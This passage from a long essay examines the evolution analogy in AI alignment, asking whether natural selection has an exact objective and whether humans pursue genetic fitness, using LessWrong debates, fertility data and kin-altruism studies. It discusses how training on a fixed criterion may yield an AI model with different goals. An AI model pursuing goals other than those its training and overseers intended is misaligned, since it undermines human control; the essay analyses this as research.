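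Another commenter under Cannell's post objects that relative frequency gives absurd results. A gene that cut a population from a million to 10 but was present in all 10 survivors would have a perfect score, and if the species died out, the measure would be undefined. Someone replied that natural selection does not try to avoid outcomes such as extinction. The objection shows that relative frequency would be a terrible thing to want, but it could still accurately describe what selection favours.

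Cannell finally argues that the exact definition doesn't matter, because humanity as a species is not a failure by any reasonable one. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an October 2023 dialogue with TekhneMakre, he says that many individuals normally fail to reproduce and that selection needs such failures to work. He is right that the size of the human population doesn't suggest failure, but it also doesn't show that selection's objective was a large population. TekhneMakre compares Cannell's reasoning to running a huge search, picking an extreme result and then claiming that the search was for that result all along.

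### Which species, and which things, count

Totals also depend on what one counts. The LessWrong writer tailcalled compared several ways to decide which species selection has favoured most. By number of individuals, the winner is supposedly *Pelagibacter communis*, a tiny ocean bacterium with about 10²⁸ members. By weight, plants, particularly trees, come first. By the energy that flows through them, algae and grasses account for most of life. tailcalled knew of no measure on which humans came first but suspected that one existed, and a commenter suggested the energy that a species controls, including its power stations and engines.

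None of these rankings shows whether humans pursue fitness. Sotala, replying to tailcalled, said that asking for the inclusive fitness of a species is something of a category mistake, since biologists normally assign fitness to variants within a species. But the rankings undermine Cannell's claim that humans have an outstanding score on any reasonable measure, because on the most literal measure, the number of organisms, one kind of bacterium outnumbers humans by about 18 orders of magnitude.

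Katja Grace goes further than Cannell in "Have we really forsaken natural selection?" She suggests that natural selection in its broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist. This includes genes that promote survival, but also catchy ideas, easily copied tools and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. She thinks humanity may be doing astonishingly well by this standard, since it has a decent chance of spreading to other stars and lasting a very long time. She grants that humanity could also destroy itself and that her definition may not match the dictionary's.

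Grace's version has a forerunner in biology. *concepts of fitness and selection* includes a definition called "Thodayan" fitness, after the geneticist J. M. Thoday, which is the chance of leaving descendants after an immense stretch of time. Gene A has high fitness when measured by number of offspring relative to competitors, but very low fitness by Thoday's standard. However, existence alone explains little about how organisms came to have their structure. Rocks collect at the bottom of a mountain without becoming more complex. Eyes and brains needed inheritance and many rounds of competition between slightly different copies.

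A reply posted under both Grace's and Cannell's posts shows why arguments of this kind are hard to settle. The history of life is consistent with selection rewarding genes for the number of their future copies in DNA molecules. It is equally consistent with a reward that also covered accurate simulations of DNA, or any other material that did the same job. Endlessly many other objectives would also fit the past. If people one day replaced their DNA with some other molecule, or uploaded their minds to computers, the result would be a great success under some of these objectives and a total failure under others.

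The objective of natural selection, the outer process, is uncertain in the same way as the inner goal of the forager in the previous section, where several goals fitted everything the forager had done. A written loss function does not have this problem, because one can apply the formula to a new case and calculate the answer. The commenter who made the list sees no point in looking for the truest version of natural selection and thinks the useful question is which version, if any, most resembles the way people will build AI.

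### Molecules and heritable traits

Even "copies of genes" can mean two things. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay critical of the whole analogy, distinguishes the molecular gene, a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a working product, from the Mendelian gene, a unit of heredity. According to the essay, people who use the argument from evolution often talk as if selection favoured making as many molecular genes as possible.

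If natural selection maximized the amount of DNA, organisms should stockpile it. Many animals need very few resources to make DNA, and an animal could carry several spare copies of its genome in each cell. Animals generally do not do this, and human red blood cells even lose their nuclei. According to the essay, selection spreads heritable traits regardless of how many molecules encode them. A woman who carried two spare genomes in every cell would have three times as much DNA, but this would not give her any more children.

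The correction is sound, but it weakens the premise only slightly. Inclusive fitness concerns copies that are *passed on*, and spare DNA in a blood cell is not passed on. The essay also admits in a footnote that transposons and viruses lie somewhere between units of heredity and molecules that simply copy themselves. Transposons are a substantial exception, since sequences derived from them make up nearly half of the human genome.

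The essay draws on this distinction to dispute a passage from the other side of the debate, whose writers grant that people may care about passing on some of their traits but doubt that anyone cares about genes specifically. The essay objects that passing on traits is precisely what propagating one's genes means. This goes too far, because people can come to resemble each other without sharing the relevant gene variants. Suppose two populations of moths turn dark through different mutations and a storm then mixes them. The two dark variants compete, and one may replace the other without any change in the moths' colour. Similarly, a man who hopes that future people will share his looks and temperament may get his wish through the children of strangers, which does nothing to spread his own gene variants.

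### The biologists' debate

In biology, the question is whether organisms look as if they were designed to maximise some quantity and, if so, which one. Hamilton concluded from his 1964 model that organisms should evolve to behave as if each were trying to maximise its own inclusive fitness. He did not mean that animals have this aim, and biologists who apply the idea to humans do not predict that people will deliberately maximise anything.

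Alan Grafen has tried since the late 1990s to give this a firmer mathematical basis, in what he calls the Formal Darwinism project. He looks for conditions under which the equations for changes in gene frequency correspond to the mathematics of an agent choosing the best available option. Stuart West and Andy Gardner also defend inclusive fitness as the quantity that organisms should appear designed to maximise. One of their reasons is that inclusive fitness counts the effects of an organism's own behaviour, which the organism can control, whereas ordinary reproductive success also includes young that survive only because of a neighbour's help.

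Critics dispute both how general inclusive fitness theory is and the claim about maximising. Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked the theory in *Nature* in 2010, and more than 130 biologists signed a reply defending it. Hamilton's model assumed that effects simply add up, and one of the main difficulties concerns cases where they don't.

Suppose one bird guarding a nest saves 1 chick, while two birds guarding it together save 5. A bird whose sister is already on guard adds 4 chicks by joining her. The same is true of the sister, so crediting each bird with the difference she makes gives a total of 8 chicks when only 5 were saved. Hamilton's rule needs a single number, B, for the benefit that each helper provides. Defenders of the rule can use an average across the population, and in this form it holds very widely. But B is close to 1 when guards are rare, because a guard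 usually works alone, and close to 4 when they are common, because she usually has a partner. The rule still correctly describes the direction of selection, but the quantity a bird would have to maximise depends on what the other birds do.

Inheritance can also prevent selection from spreading the fittest design to everyone. In places with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant are better protected than people with none, while two copies cause serious illness. Having exactly one copy is fittest there, but when both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children will have two copies and another quarter will have none.

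Many biologists who accept all this still find it useful to ask what an organism would do if it were maximising inclusive fitness. The Yukon squirrels behaved much as they would if they were maximising it. An approximation that works well for squirrels and orphans is enough for a field biologist, but the "very exact" function of item 16 would have to give the right answer even where the approximation fails.

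### The versions that survive

The premise is false if it means that natural selection has an exact, simple objective like a training program's, or that selection steadily increases a species' numbers or average reproductive success. A narrower version is true. Within a population, heritable variants that can be expected to leave more copies than their competitors tend to become more common. This holds for light and dark moths, and for bacteria at each stage of the toxin cycle.

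During the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre stopped describing humans as misaligned with evolution, on the grounds that evolution has no preferences about the long-run future for anyone to be misaligned with. A program that searches for fast chip designs likewise produces fast chips reliably but has no goal for the world in which people will use them. TekhneMakre instead proposed the term "selection-misalignment" for cases where a process selects hard for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. This narrower claim requires only a description of what the process favoured while it was shaping the agent. For human ancestors, "leaving more copies than competitors" is a reasonable description.

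Because natural selection did not supply an exact and simple objective, the human case cannot support the argument that even such an objective failed, so a better-specified one would fail too. If humans do not pursue reproductive success, their case can still serve as a counterexample to the claim that strong selection always produces an agent that pursues what the process selected for.

Sotala's more hopeful inference, that an AI trained on a constant criterion should be more likely than humans to adopt it, does not follow automatically either. The forager's loss function was exact, simple and constant throughout training, but it was still consistent with a forager that cared only about sweetness.

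## Whether humans pursue genetic fitness

Premise 2 is that humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness. Researchers who apply evolutionary theory to human behaviour argued over this long before the 2022 essays. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an idea from one side of that dispute, that organisms act on evolved drives and habits without aiming at fitness.

### Adaptation-executors

In the 1980s, many of these researchers counted offspring. For instance, if Tibetan marriages between one woman and several men left more descendants in certain conditions, they took this as support for a Darwinian account of the custom. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested that the social systems within a species might all come from one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity".

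Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, replied that no brain could work by the rule "leave more gene copies", any more than a chess program could consist only of the rule "win". "Win" defines success but doesn't help the program choose a move. Similarly, a hungry child can't use "leave more gene copies" to decide which berries to eat. A working mind needs tastes, fears and attractions that respond to things it can detect. Symons gives the example of men's attraction to young women. Selection could not build a detector for age itself, only for visible features that correlated with age over many generations. Where contraception is common, women keep those features longer than they did in ancestral conditions, so the features have become a poorer guide to age.

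The chess comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Symons wants. Real chess programs contain the rule for winning, along with methods for searching and judging positions. A mind could likewise hold fitness as its highest goal and use tastes and fears as shortcuts. Symons has shown that the goal of fitness would not be enough by itself, but we need evidence about humans to know whether their minds contain it.

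Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, attribute the view that organisms try to maximise fitness to people's tendency to explain things by goals. Natural selection involves feedback, which looks a little like goal-seeking, and some mechanisms in the brain really do seek goals. People can easily confuse the two and conclude that organisms strive for whatever selection favours. But selection acted on an organism's ancestors and could not respond to the conditions in which the organism now lives. Tooby and Cosmides argue that behaviour still promotes fitness when the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to the organism's evolved machinery. They do not object to modelling animals as fitness maximisers, as long as this is understood as a metaphor.

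Evolutionary psychologists call an organism that acts on its evolved traits, rather than pursuing genetic fitness itself, an adaptation-executor. Yudkowsky and Grognor's *Adaptation Executors* illustrates the term with taste buds, which do not start making lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting when a person eats too many calories and too few micronutrients.

Symons gives the harsher example of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both of which had reached them recently. An anthropologist who lived with them knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked home the same day to get a supply that would last 12 hours. Heavy smokers damaged their health and gave up chances to earn food and goods, and Efe men with fewer goods were less likely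 to obtain wives. Symons expects no hidden benefit that would reconcile this behaviour with the assumption that people maximise fitness, because selection never had the chance to adapt human brains to these drugs.

Behaviour that reduces genetic fitness does not by itself refute the view that humans pursue fitness, since someone who pursued it could still make mistakes. Symons makes the similar point that behaviour that increases fitness shows only that something in the brain produces that behaviour. The informative cases are those in which people know how their choices will affect reproduction.

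### Three imaginary offers

Soares tries to create such cases by thought experiment in his October 2022 post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, which separates three claims about human and AI goals.

In the first, someone offers to replace a person's enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that serves the same purpose by calculation. Enjoying a landscape may once have led people to settle in safe places with plenty of food, and the module would choose such places with more foresight. If the person fears becoming less attractive to partners, the offer includes just enough extra attractiveness to compensate. A fitness maximiser should accept, but Soares would refuse.

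The second case concerns children who move from biological bodies into computers and leave their genomes behind. Soares expects that parents would still love them and would not feel that almost everything of value had been lost. The case separates children from their genes, which normally go together, so it could show which of the two Cannell's ancient Sumerian wanted.

The third offer is to be killed at once and have one's atoms rebuilt into a being that promotes one's genes as effectively as those atoms can. A fitness maximiser would consider this close to the best offer imaginable, but Soares expects most people to find it abhorrent. His own refusal depends on what the replacement would pursue, since he says he would eagerly accept one that pursued what he himself would value on full reflection, partly because he would expect it to bring him back.

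A commenter objected that such answers are weak evidence. In present-day society, agreeing to give up beauty for the sake of reproduction would usually lower a person's fitness, presumably because other people would find it repellent. Most people would therefore say no even if they were maximising fitness. The commenter concluded that nobody can find out what an intelligence is optimising for by asking what it would do in hypothetical situations.

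Another reader replied that people can still consider the offers in private. The first commenter answered that people are imperfect liars, so a fitness maximiser might do best to believe its own acceptable answer, and that anyone who suspected they would reach an unacceptable answer might avoid looking for it. A version of this idea predates the post. According to Symons, the researchers he criticised argued that people don't consciously strive for fitness because they pursue it more effectively when they are unaware of doing so.

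The objection weakens the thought experiments as evidence, since what people say about themselves fits either hypothesis. But it does not weaken evidence from their behavior, because even an unconscious pursuit of fitness would have to affect some of their choices. Fear of disapproval is a reason to deny wanting a hundred descendants, but a much weaker reason to turn down a chance to have them anonymously.

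### Fertility, contraception and sperm banks

World fertility was 5.3 births per woman in 1963, according to Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025). The United Nations puts it at 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 now. Without migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to stay the same size in the long run. This replacement level is slightly above two mainly because some girls die before they can have children and slightly more boys than girls are born. In 2024, 131 of 237 countries and areas, with 68 per cent of the world's population, were below 2.1, according to the UN figures in N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*. They now include countries that are not rich, such as Bangladesh, Mexico and Vietnam, which have all fallen below replacement since 2013, according to Axios' *Historic first* (2026).

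Fertility in the world as a whole may also have fallen below replacement level. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who used the latest birth registrations to lower the UN estimate for 2026 from 2.23 births per woman to at most 2.19. That is just under the 2.20 they calculate as the worldwide replacement level, and they accept that so small a difference could be a measurement error. The gap is too large for that in some countries, such as Thailand, which had 0.87 births per woman in 2025, and Colombia, which had 1.01. With a replacement level of 2.1, Thailand's rate would make each generation about 41 per cent as large as the one before.

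A birth rate above replacement level does not show that people are pursuing fitness. About two dozen countries in sub-Saharan Africa have at least 4 births per woman, according to Global Issues, but a mother of five may care no more about gene copies than a mother of one. Low birth rates can also understate how many children people want. In a United Nations Population Fund survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries, nearly one in five expected to have fewer children than they would like, or none. But most respondents considered two or three children ideal, according to Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis*, so even without obstacles they would aim for well below the number many of them could have.

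Contraception separates sex from reproduction. People who wanted sex only as a means to reproduction would have little use for contraception except to time their births, since parents who space their children widely may raise more of them to adulthood. That does not explain why a healthy couple would decide that two children are enough and prevent a third. Ignorance doesn't explain their choice either. Symons points out that such couples know that others much like them, with ordinary incomes, have very large families, yet few choose to do the same.

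Sperm donation is a clearer test because a donor can have biological children without having to raise them. Yet sperm banks generally pay their donors, and most men never apply. If men pursued genetic fitness, many would queue to donate, and the banks could charge them.

The comparison needs some care, because most applicants would fail. One informal estimate puts acceptance rates between 1 and 10 per cent, and customers pass over some of the men who are accepted. Banks also require regular donations, with abstinence in between, which can interfere with finding a partner. Suppose that a bank accepts 5 per cent of applicants, that customers choose half of those, and that each chosen donor fathers 10 children. The expected return on an application is then

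0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 children

These figures for donors are invented, but even if donating produced several times fewer children, it would take only an afternoon of forms and tests, while raising one child takes many years. A man who cared only about fitness would at least look into donating. Some men do donate to have as many descendants as possible, but they are rare enough to make news.

Those who think humans maximise genetic fitness could answer that contraception and sperm banks are too new for humans to have adapted to them. Selection may now favour people with a stronger desire for children, since sexual desire alone no longer leads to births as reliably. But if humans need many generations of selection to adjust to sperm banks, they are executing adaptations rather than pursuing fitness, because someone who pursued fitness would adjust on learning that sperm banks exist.

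### Whether small families pay off later

People who have few children can still have many descendants if those children do especially well. Mace's *When not to have another baby* discusses this in human behavioural ecology, the study of how people's behaviour varies with their circumstances and affects their reproduction. Mace argues that having as many births as possible does not necessarily maximise reproductive success, and that a "Darwinian demon" that reproduced at the fastest possible rate would not succeed in the real world. Parents have limited food, money and attention, so each additional child may reduce the prospects of the others.

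In 1986, Vining challenged evolutionary accounts of human behaviour by observing that high-status families in modern societies did not use their greater resources to have more children (recounted in Liu and Lummaa, 2013). One response was that having fewer children might eventually lead to more descendants, because parents can give each child more education and wealth, and these advantages might pass down the generations.

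The advantage would have to be large. For a couple with two children to have as many grandchildren as a couple with four, each of the two must have twice as many children as each of the four. To have as many great-grandchildren, the smaller family's members must have about 41 per cent more children each in two successive generations.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, looked for such an effect in Swedish records. They traced 98 per cent of the babies born alive at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929 and excluded those who later emigrated for good, which left 13,672 people. They then used Swedish registers to identify these people's descendants up to the end of 2009, by which time some of the original group had great-great-grandchildren.

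The researchers first compared people who grew up in families of different sizes, adjusting for social class, birthweight, the mother's age and other early circumstances. Those from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. They were also more likely to enter university and had higher incomes. These benefits were greatest in families already well off, and most were still detectable, though weaker, two generations later.

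Small families brought no lasting reproductive benefit. Children from large families were somewhat more likely to die young, but after that first generation, descendants of small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or marry by 40, and if anything they had slightly fewer children.

Goodman and colleagues also estimated the long-term fitness of each person in the original group. For every living descendant, they multiplied relatedness to that person by the number of further children the descendant could expect to have, given age, sex and existing children. They then added up the results:

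estimated fitness = sum of (relatedness × expected further children)

Suppose a woman has four grandchildren who can each expect one more child, and two young great-grandchildren who can each expect 1.8. Her relatedness is one quarter to each grandchild and one eighth to each great-grandchild, so her estimated fitness is 4 × 0.25 × 1 + 2 × 0.125 × 1.8 = 1.45. Her own children add nothing if they are too old to have more.

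Estimated fitness rose in nearly a straight line as the number of children increased (correlation 0.84). Some correlation was inevitable, because all later descendants come through the children. But if small families increased fitness in the long run, estimated fitness should have peaked at a moderate number of children, and instead it kept rising about as steeply among the largest families. The original group had 1.7 children each on average, far below the number that would have maximised their fitness by this measure.

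The study has limits, some of which Goodman and colleagues acknowledge. It follows one generation from one part of a country with an unusually strong welfare state, and it has no genetic data. They called for similar studies elsewhere, although earlier research on men in Albuquerque, American military personnel and German physicians had also found no reproductive benefit from small families, over a shorter period. The Swedish study counts only direct descendants, so it leaves out help given to other relatives, which is part of inclusive fitness. It also assumes that the birth and death rates of 2009 will continue. If inherited wealth matters mainly during a famine or an invasion, Swedish records from these years would be unlikely to show its effect.

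Goodman and colleagues think their results fit an explanation proposed by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan. He argued that people evolved to seek wealth and status and to weigh having children against them, because for most of human history people with more wealth and status tended to have more surviving children. In a modern economy, almost all children survive, and schooling and careers can absorb as much effort as parents can give, so the same motives now lead to small families. In this account, wealth and status are proxies for genetic fitness, and parents who have fewer children in order to gain them are executing adaptations in new conditions.

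Many researchers still use fitness maximisation as a tool. Low, in *A Biologist's Perspective on Human Evolutionary Demography*, credits it with striking advances in the study of birth and death rates. This is compatible with Kaplan's explanation, since considering what would have raised fitness in the past is a good way to guess which motives selection produced.

Even if the Swedish data had shown a benefit, this would not have been evidence that parents pursue fitness, because parents who wanted their children to do well at school would have had more descendants as a side effect. To find out, one would have to tell parents which family size leads to the most descendants and see whether they changed their plans. Someone who pursued fitness would plan to have more children after reading Goodman and colleagues' paper.

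### Knowing about fitness without pursuing it

The evidence supports premise 2 as a claim about most people. Some people may still pursue fitness, and people may love their children and relatives deeply, but it is very hard to believe that ordinary people choose their actions, consciously or otherwise, by the expected number of copies of their genes. Fertility figures alone would not establish this, because they reflect obstacles to having children as well as preferences. The stronger evidence is that most people who know how to have many more descendants, and could easily do so, are not interested.

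Many of these people also represent fitness without pursuing it, like the biologist who uses contraception. Students learn about natural selection at school, and some learn Hamilton's rule at university, but this has no noticeable effect on how many children they want.

Humans learned about genetic fitness very late, however, after selection had already built hunger, lust and parental love into brains that had no concept of it. Humans are therefore not an example of a species that understood fitness while selection was shaping its motives.

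## The reply that humans value kin and offspring

A man who would never apply to a sperm bank may still spend decades supporting his children, and he might risk his life for them. Critics of the argument from evolution think this devotion is better evidence about human goals than contraception. Natural selection favoured people who had children, kept them alive and helped their relatives, and most people today want to do these things for their own sake. Parents also plan for their children's welfare by saving for school fees, moving to safer districts and choosing guardians in case the parents die. On this view, much of what selection favoured did become a human goal.

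People also tend to favour relatives in roughly the order Hamilton's rule suggests. Adults say they would be more willing to go to jail or donate a kidney for their own child than for a niece, a nephew or a friend's child, according to *Investigating the detection of parent-child relationships in early childhood*. *Going That Extra Mile* reports that people travel further to see close relatives than distant ones. *Kinship and altruism* (Madsen, Tunney and colleagues, 2007) lists many other examples. Wills tend to divide estates broadly in proportion to relatedness, and subsistence farmers are twice as likely to cooperate with relatives as with other people.

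Someone who makes this reply can accept that hardly anyone thinks about gene copies. A mother who takes her sick daughter to a distant hospital does so because she expects it to keep the girl alive. She is pursuing her daughter's survival in the full sense, and the survival of offspring is a large part of fitness.

### Three evolved desires

Kaj Sotala makes a version of this reply in his 2023 post on fitness. He objects to the familiar story in which selection gave people a desire for sex, sex led to babies, and contraception then broke the connection. Sex could never have been enough, because a human baby needs years of care. Sotala thinks people have at least three separate desires, each for its own sake:

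- to have sex;
- to have children;
- to care for and protect children, including other people's.

Sotala also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that human behaviour stopped matching fitness during a recent burst of technology that included contraception. People limited their families long before that, by killing newborns or leaving them to die. He takes his examples from *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of child-rearing across cultures. The Ache, foragers who moved through dangerous forest in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed each family three children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, whose women often had several brief affairs before settling into a marriage, 54 of the 141 births that anthropologists counted ended in infanticide.

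How many children people wanted also depended on how hard children were to raise and how much work they could do. Foragers had to carry and feed their children for years and had small families, while neighbouring farmers, who could put children to work, had larger ones. Sotala concludes that selection gave humans a way of weighing children against other things, and that they still use it. He mentions the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning modern people to the habits of foragers. If so, human motives have always produced small families in conditions like today's.

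The history is a useful correction, but limiting births can raise fitness. Suppose a forager could have a child every two years for 20 years, but only a quarter would survive because she cannot carry two at once. If she has a child every four years instead, 60 per cent survive. The first plan gives her 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 surviving children and the second 5 × 0.6 = 3, so selection would favour motives that led her to the second. A couple in a rich country who stop at two could usually raise several more, so similar motives now leave them with fewer descendants, as Goodman and colleagues found in Sweden.

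The commenter leogao made much the same point to Sotala. He agreed that humans still have the drives that selection gave them, including a desire for children, but said these drives now lead to fewer and fewer children. Sotala accepted that falling birth rates might count as a large change, but gave them less weight than the fact that most individuals still want children, partly because the fall is recent and may not last. In a 2022 survey he cites, 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any. The other 78 per cent had or wanted children, but this figure does not distinguish people who want one child from people who want ten.

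Sotala's account therefore conflicts with the story about contraception more than with premise 2. If people weigh children against art, comfort and status, as he says they always have, they are not pursuing fitness above everything else.

### The claim that some people maximise fitness

Shoshannah Tekofsky went further in *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a reply to Soares's October 2022 post. She knew people, mostly women, who made every major decision with the number and quality of their offspring in mind. They chose partners who were healthy and likely to be good parents, and ruled out careers that would leave no room for a family. Tekofsky thought they were a minority but would soon be the majority, because everyone else was having so few children.

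Tekofsky also thought that Soares's imaginary offers put people off for the wrong reasons. People may refuse to trade their enjoyment of scenery for a calculating module because they fear brain surgery and don't trust the surgeon. She replaced the surgery with pills, including one that makes people crave exactly the foods their bodies need. She imagined a perfect partner who would die if exposed to fine art, and expected most single people to want to meet this partner anyway.

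One commenter would gladly have taken the food pill to lose weight and live longer, and had not thought about having more children. Accepting such an offer is therefore weak evidence that someone is pursuing genetic fitness, since health and love are attractive for other reasons.

Tekofsky's best example was a fertility doctor who secretly used his own sperm to treat patients. Another commenter replied that even doctors like this had not tried very hard. None was known to have bribed colleagues to use his sperm or spent his savings on a dozen surrogate mothers, although a doctor could afford to.

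Another objection concerned a feeling Tekofsky began to have during her first pregnancy, that she was part of an organism that spanned generations. She took this as a sign that she was optimising for fitness, but a commenter argued the opposite. Someone who had been pursuing inclusive fitness all along would already have felt this way about her cousins, with a weight of one eighth, and about their children, with a weight of one sixteenth. Pregnancy would have added one more relative, with a weight of one half. A strong new feeling that begins with pregnancy looks much more like maternal love, which evolved for that situation.

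Tekofsky was persuaded, marked the essay as deprecated, and wrote that she no longer endorsed its title or main point. She had been using "optimizer" in an everyday sense, mixed with her own feeling of optimising, while Soares meant something stricter. In the essay, she had already turned down his offer to be killed and replaced by something that would spread her genes, and called herself "a bit of a mediocre IGF optimizer" for doing so.

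Her observation that some people organise their lives around having a family still holds despite the retraction. A father who commented under Soares's post gave answers that Soares would not have expected. He would consider giving up his enjoyment of everything he saw in exchange for ten more children with his wife, if having them was painless and the family could provide for them. He also said he obviously cared whether his children had genomes. But he thought most people behave as if they want a certain number of children with good prospects, and slow down once they have them. A person who pursued fitness would not slow down at any particular number.

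### Pain endured for relatives

Most evidence that people favour close relatives comes from surveys and from records of who helped whom. People often act differently from how they say they would, and records cannot easily isolate the effect of kinship, because relatives also spend more time together and return each other's favours. Madsen and colleagues thought neither kind of evidence was enough, so they designed an experiment in which helping a relative was painful.

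Participants sat against a wall as if on a chair, with their thighs and calves at right angles. This ski-training exercise becomes steadily more uncomfortable, and after about 100 seconds the pain increases sharply. The longer they held the position, the more money someone received. On different days the recipient was the participant, a parent or sibling (relatedness one half), a grandparent, aunt, uncle, niece or nephew (one quarter), or a cousin (one eighth). The experimenters chose the relative from a list and posted a cheque. Participants knew who would be paid but were not told the purpose of the study.

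In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students earned 40 pence for themselves or a relative for every 20 seconds they held a painful position. They held it longer for themselves than for a parent or sibling, and longer for a parent or sibling than for relatives with a relatedness of one quarter. But there was no overall difference between those relatives and cousins, whose relatedness is one eighth, and the men lasted longer for cousins. The second experiment, with 40 London students at 70 pence for every 20 seconds, added a best friend and a children's charity. Times again tended to fall as relatedness fell, although the students did not last reliably longer for themselves than for a parent or sibling. In a third experiment, Zulu participants in South Africa also endured more for closer relatives.

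Madsen and colleagues conclude that people in both cultures behave in accordance with Hamilton's rule. The results support the direction of the effect better than its size. Hamilton's rule concerns offspring gained and lost, and £2 is too little to change how many children anyone has. Times also should not be proportional to relatedness, even for someone who weighted each relative's money exactly by r. If the discomfort of each further second doubled every 20 seconds, for example, that person would stop 20 seconds earlier each time r halved, so the drops in time from self to sibling, from sibling to aunt and from aunt to cousin should all be equal. The Oxford students showed the first two drops but not the third, though the group was so small that a real third drop could easily have been missed.

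The rule also gives no reason to suffer for an unrelated friend, unless the friend is likely to return the favour. Freya Harrison of Oxford University had 19 members of a research group each do the same exercise for themselves and for four colleagues. They endured more for close friends than for acquaintances, and sometimes more than they did for themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Paying the painful price for friendship* (2011). This fits the view of Madsen and colleagues that kinship is a baseline to which people add reciprocity, obligation and moral feeling. It does not settle whether relatedness affects people directly or mainly through closeness, which researchers still debate. Some evidence suggests that students prefer to help the relatives they feel emotionally close to.

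### How people recognise a sibling

Nobody can see genes, so a mind that favours relatives must identify them by other cues. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, looked for the cues people use to recognise siblings. A child could not learn which cues predict relatedness without already knowing who was related. Lieberman et al. argue that selection must therefore have supplied cues that were reliable in ancestral conditions.

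The researchers tested two cues that people might use to recognise a sibling. An older child can see the mother caring for a newborn, which is excellent evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child did not see the older one's infancy, but can rely on how long the two have lived together while their parents were raising them. More than 600 people answered questions about their families, how often they did favours for a particular sibling, and how much they would be willing to do for them. They also answered questions about incest, since the same recognition system should discourage people from mating with close relatives.

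Both cues worked as predicted. Among 185 people describing a sibling whose infancy they had not seen, those who had lived with the sibling longer were more generous. In samples of 114 and 156 people, those who had lived together longer also felt more disgust at the idea of sex with the sibling. Among 128 people describing a younger sibling, having seen their mother care for the baby had a correlation of 0.32 with generosity, or 0.22 after adjusting for time spent living together. Time together had a correlation of 0.24 with generosity, but only 0.04 after adjusting for having seen the mother's care. Older siblings apparently ignore time together, the weaker cue, when they have seen their mother care for the baby.

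Lieberman and colleagues infer that the brain combines these cues into a single estimate of relatedness, or kinship index, for each familiar person. If they are right, people have an internal representation of r, one of the three quantities in Hamilton's rule, and use it when deciding whom to help. This is considerable support for the reply, since selection seems to have produced brains that estimate part of what determines whether helping is favored by selection. But a brain can estimate r without estimating how many gene copies an action will add.

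One of these cues, time spent living together, predicted generosity toward a sibling better than people's beliefs about whether the sibling was biological, even for siblings they believed to be adopted or step-siblings. These are correlations between questionnaire answers, so another feature of family life could be responsible, but Lieberman and colleagues found that time together did not predict generosity to people outside the sibling pair. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* similarly found that living together had more influence than genetic relatedness in families that combine children of different parents. *Family ties* describes the consensus view as being that humans and other primates identify relatives mainly by associations such as living together. Physical resemblance also has some effect.

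Sexual aversion follows the same pattern. Anthropologists have studied unrelated people who grew up together in communal nurseries, or in the same house as the child they were later to marry. In these unusual conditions, the anthropologists found fewer marriages or fewer births within marriage, and more divorce and infidelity. Because these people were unrelated, avoiding each other protected no child from inbreeding.

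### Hamilton's rule and an adopted sibling

When a sibling is adopted, caring about kin and pursuing fitness require different actions. Hamilton's rule can also be written as rb − c > 0, as in *The inclusive fitness controversy*. Suppose a woman can help a sibling raise three more children but will have one fewer child of her own. For a full sibling, the result is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so helping raises her inclusive fitness. For an unrelated adopted sibling, it is 0 × 3 − 1 = −1, and even a larger benefit to the sibling couldn't make up for her loss, because r is zero.

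But if she grew up with him, her kinship index for him is about one half, the value for a brother, so she helps him. She would make the opposite mistake with a full sister who grew up in another family and met her only as an adult.

| Sibling | Actual r | Treated as | Does she help? | Change in her inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling, raised together | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | +0.5 |
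| Adopted sibling, raised together | 0 | 0.5 | Yes | −1 |
| Full sibling, raised apart | 0.5 | 0 | No | 0, when she could have gained 0.5 |

Selection could still have produced this way of caring. The r in Hamilton's rule is an average over everyone a trait leads its bearers to help. If 95 of every 100 children raised together in the past were full siblings and the rest were unrelated, the average was 0.475. Since 0.475 × 3 − 1 = 0.425, which is above zero, the trait would have spread even though some help went to unrelated children. With the same benefit and cost, it would have spread as long as more than two thirds of the children raised together were full siblings.

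One could say that the woman does pursue the welfare of her genetic relatives and has misidentified one. In the forager example, telling the forager the truth distinguished a mistaken belief from a different goal. Adoption often provides the same test, because many people know that a brother is adopted. If they wanted to help carriers of their genes, knowing this should have changed how much they were willing to do for him. In the families that Lieberman and colleagues studied, the years of living together still affected how much they were willing to do.

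A defender could answer that the kinship index is itself a sort of belief, held by a part of the brain that does not receive the news. That may describe the mechanism accurately, but it does not explain why people who know the facts so rarely regard their love for an adopted brother as an error they would like to correct. Someone who pursued fitness would regard it that way, as a dieter might regard a craving, but most people care about the brother himself.

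### Wanting a genetic child

The choices of infertile couples are better evidence that some people care about genes. In the early 1990s, doctors began treating men with very few working sperm by injecting a single sperm into an egg. The woman has to take hormones and undergo a procedure to collect her eggs. Insemination with a donor's sperm is usually simpler and cheaper, yet many couples choose the injection so that the child will be genetically the man's own. Many also go through several rounds of treatment before considering adoption.

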